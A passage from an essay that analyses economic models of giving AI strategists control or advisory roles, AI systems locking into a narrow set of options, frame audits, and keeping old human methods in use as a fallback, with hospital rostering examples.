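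In the model, an AI strategist can work through control, by making a decision itself, or through influence, by announcing a recommendation that the responsible manager follows with probability $\rho$. If the AI's choice is right with probability $\nu_S$ and the manager's own choice with probability $\nu_P$, influence leads to the right choice with probability

$$\rho\,\nu_S+(1-\rho)\,\nu_P$$

Giving an AI control over decisions adds less when managers already follow most of its recommendations. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the manager 60 per cent. If the manager follows 40 per cent of the recommendations, the decision is right 72 per cent of the time, and giving the AI control would add 18 percentage points. If the manager follows 90 per cent, the decision is right 87 per cent of the time, and control would add only three points.

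Trust matters even more when several people have to act together. If three departments each independently have an 80 per cent chance of following the plan, all three will follow it about half the time. Following only part of the new plan can be worse than following all of it or keeping the old one, for example if the wards discharge patients early but the pharmacy keeps its old hours.

Gans concludes that where people doubt a capable AI, an institution might give it formal control first, let it prove itself, and then reduce its role to advice as trust grows. This runs against cautious staging. He illustrates the problem with a *Star Trek* episode in which an android takes command of a starship and nearly provokes a mutiny by not explaining its orders. The crew understand the orders only after the plan has worked.

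That order makes sense if the institution already knows that the AI is better than its managers. The formula treats $\nu_S$ as given, but the purpose of the early stages is to find out what it is. If the numbers were reversed, so that the AI was right 60 per cent of the time and the managers 90, the managers' reluctance would protect the institution, and giving the AI control would remove that protection. The formula also assumes that managers follow good and bad advice equally often, but experienced staff may well spot some of the bad advice. A hospital could still use part of the idea. After running the AI's roster alongside the old one, it could give the AI control of one ward's roster for a few weeks, so that staff could judge a plan their colleagues had actually followed.

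In the magazine article, Gans also recommends step-by-step explanations, records of successes and failures, and human go-betweens who turn the AI's analysis into stories that suit each audience. The records are the safest of these because staff can check them. A go-between with a good story could win unearned trust, as GPT-4's written reasons did in the MIT Solve competition. Go-betweens would help more by telling staff which steps they must not change, what to expect in the first week, and what result should make them stop. Staff could then recognise that a promised result has failed to appear, even if they don't understand the plan.

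### What happens when nobody tries anything else

An institution whose plan has succeeded for years may stop looking for a better one. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen even if the AI learns perfectly from its results. Each company in the model lets an AI choose among a vast but finite number of business models. The AI sees the results of only the options it chooses. Its forecasts for the chosen option become almost perfect, but its forecasts for the others may stay wrong forever.

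The paper's example is two companies selling the same product. The price is 100 minus the total quantity they sell, each unit costs 10 to make, and one time in ten the price is at some other level by chance. The true averages below, calculated from the paper's figures, are for one company while its rival keeps selling 22.5 units.

| Quantity the company sells | Profit the AI expects at the start | True average profit |
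|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 837 | 959 |
| 30 | 778 | 1,080 |
| 45 | 534 | 1,026 |

The AI starts with 22.5 units because that choice has the highest estimated profit. The actual profit is higher still, which strengthens the AI's preference, so it never tries the two alternatives, both of which would have earned more. But the alternatives may not be better in the long run. If the rival also moved to 30 units, both companies would earn less than before, and only their customers would gain.

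A person could break the pattern by adding an option that the AI did not have, but may have little reason to. In the model, a manager searches for a new option only if

$$\eta\,\delta^{d}\,\frac{(2\omega-1)\,s}{1-\delta}>K+\varphi+\eta\,(1-\delta^{d})\,V$$

Here $\eta$ is the chance that the search succeeds, $s$ the yearly saving it would bring, and $\omega$ the chance that the company keeps the saving instead of setting off a price war. The search costs $K$, the disruption costs $\varphi$, and business takes $d$ years to settle again. $\delta$ is the value today of one unit of money a year from now, and $V$ is the value of carrying on as before.

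Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.95, $d$ is 2, $\omega$ is 0.8, $s$ is 10, and $K$ and $\varphi$ add up to 25. The left side is then about 54. If the present business is worth 400, the right side is about 45 and the search is worthwhile. If the business is worth 1,000, the right side is about 74 and the search is not worthwhile. The manager therefore has less reason to look for another plan when the AI's plan is doing well. But the last term counts all profit during the adjustment as lost. A company that could try the new option in one town first would lose far less, so staging can justify a search that the formula rules out.

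Neshenko and Ryall recommend "frame audits", in which managers periodically ask whether the AI is choosing from too narrow a set of options or tracking too few kinds of result. They also recommend an extra audit after repeated forecast errors, repeated breaches of a limit or an outside shock. They assign the audits to people because they assume that current AI cannot sense what it has left out. Among other evidence, they cite AI's poor scores on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, but later models, such as OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, did far better. The problem does not depend on their assumption about AI, because any person or machine that learns only from the options already in use can overlook others. A second AI with different data might find a missing option as well as a manager could.

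A stronger reason to keep human alternatives in use is that a condition for withdrawing the new strategy is useless if nobody can still run the old method. The British tank brigades in Kuo's account had to relearn in battle what the army had given up. Using the old method regularly also gives the institution an up-to-date comparison with the new one. A hospital that uses the old roster one day in ten gets about 36 such days a year, roughly as many as it needed in the first trial.

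Keeping the old method in partial use means that some people get the worse method. If the AI's roster saves each patient ten minutes, using the old one on a tenth of days loses the average patient one minute, which most hospitals could accept. If the AI's plan saved lives, hospitals could not accept using the old one on real patients, and staff would have to practise it in drills instead. Drills take staff away from patients, and people who only practise a method will not be as good at it as those who once used it every day. The old method may also stop being a real alternative, for example when forecasters who are supposed to give an independent view can see the AI's answer.

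An institution should decide how much of its old method to keep based on how quickly a failure would do harm and how long people would need to relearn that method. Google can restore an old scheduling rule in hours, so it doesn't need engineers to practice assigning jobs by hand. If an emergency department loses its AI during a night shift, it needs people on that shift who already know how to draw up a roster.
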